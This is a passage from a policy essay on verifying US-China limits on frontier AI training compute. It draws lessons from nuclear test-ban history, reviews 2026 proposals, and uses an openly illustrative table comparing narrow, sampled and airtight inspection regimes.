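A better monitoring system could therefore make agreement harder to reach. The argument is plausible, but Daley doesn't measure how strong the effect is, and the history is mixed. Decades of progress in seismology did not persuade the Senate in 1999, but before 1963 better seismology led the Americans to ask for fewer inspections. The effect is probably weakest when a new instrument replaces an intrusive method instead of adding to it.

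Daley makes two main suggestions for slowing the cycle. One is *filterability*, which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what the verifier collected and kept. It is still unknown whether this can work against a hostile state. The other is to have a trusted panel test possible ways of cheating and publish its conclusions without the methods. A government that wanted more access would then have to point to a tested weakness. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI will need much shorter cycles.

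### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

Daley lists the questions that a standard has to answer, including how large a run the verifier must detect, with what probability and how quickly. Recent proposals tend to be less precise. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that it makes sense for a state to hold back only when it has "sufficient confidence" that its rival faces limits too. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that verification would let every member of an agreement confirm that nobody had exceeded a cap on training computation. Taken literally, this would require the certainty that Nitze said no system could provide.

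The United States and China have begun with something easier. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system can be useful without a detection standard, because a state may want to warn its rival about a danger to both, but it doesn't protect against a state that chooses to stay silent. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States also use the talks to prepare verification measures.

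The most notable joint attempt to do this is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. Its 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. In the running example, these might include inspectors' visits, cryptographic proofs about declared runs, and power sensors in data centres. The paper's summary says that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. It does not propose an error rate or a deadline for detection.

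The joint authorship matters because the two sides in the Cold War disagreed about where to start. American negotiators wanted a workable system of control before promising to disarm. Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the limits first, and regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. One Soviet ambassador compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. Chinese and Western researchers who study verification together before any limit exists at least avoid that dispute.

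### A choice among three regimes

Two states that wanted a standard for the running example could compare complete regimes instead of arguing about one number at a time. Suppose they have three options:

- The *narrow* regime raises the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A forbidden run then uses ten times as much chip time, so two random checks a day are as effective as 20 would be under the old limit.
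- The *sampled* regime keeps the limit at 10²⁵. The verifier makes 20 checks a day, traces chip sales, and gets access within six days of a suspicious result.
- The *airtight* regime adds permanent inspectors who can enter any building in the country and read any code.

With 20 checks a day, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of sampling a hidden run on declared chips by the time the run is half finished. The other chances of detection in the table are invented. So are the values and costs, which use an arbitrary scale where having no agreement scores zero.

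| | Narrow | Sampled | Airtight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a run on declared chips in time | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Chance of catching a run at a hidden site in time | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Largest gain from cheating that it deters | 2.3 times the loss | 0.67 times the loss | 1.5 times the loss |
| Value to each state if both comply | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost to each state of exposed secrets | 1 | 3 | 12 |
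| Net value | 5 | 7 | −2 |

Every regime is weakest against hidden sites, so that weakness determines what the regime can deter. The narrow regime does best against them because 100,000 chips are much harder to hide than 10,000.

If each state would gain half as much from a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations as it would lose if caught, the sampled regime is the best choice because it deters cheating and has the highest net value. The airtight regime would catch more cheating, but both states would rather have no agreement than expose so many secrets.

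If the gain equals the loss, deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance of detection, and the sampled regime provides only 40 per cent. The narrow regime could still deter cheating. If a run ten times larger were worth twice as much to the cheater, the required chance would be 67 per cent, and this regime provides 70 per cent. The drawback would be similar to that of the 1963 treaty, since undeclared runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would probably become routine.

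Better equipment could change the choice. If something like Cankaya's sealed room reduced the harm from exposure in the airtight regime from 12 to 4, that regime's net value would rise to 6, higher than the narrow regime's. Better AI analysis could later increase that harm again.

If the gain were nine times the loss, none of the three regimes would deter cheating. The states would first have to make cheating less attractive, perhaps by agreeing that if one of them carried out a hidden run, its rival could immediately match it and chip-making countries would stop supplying the cheater.
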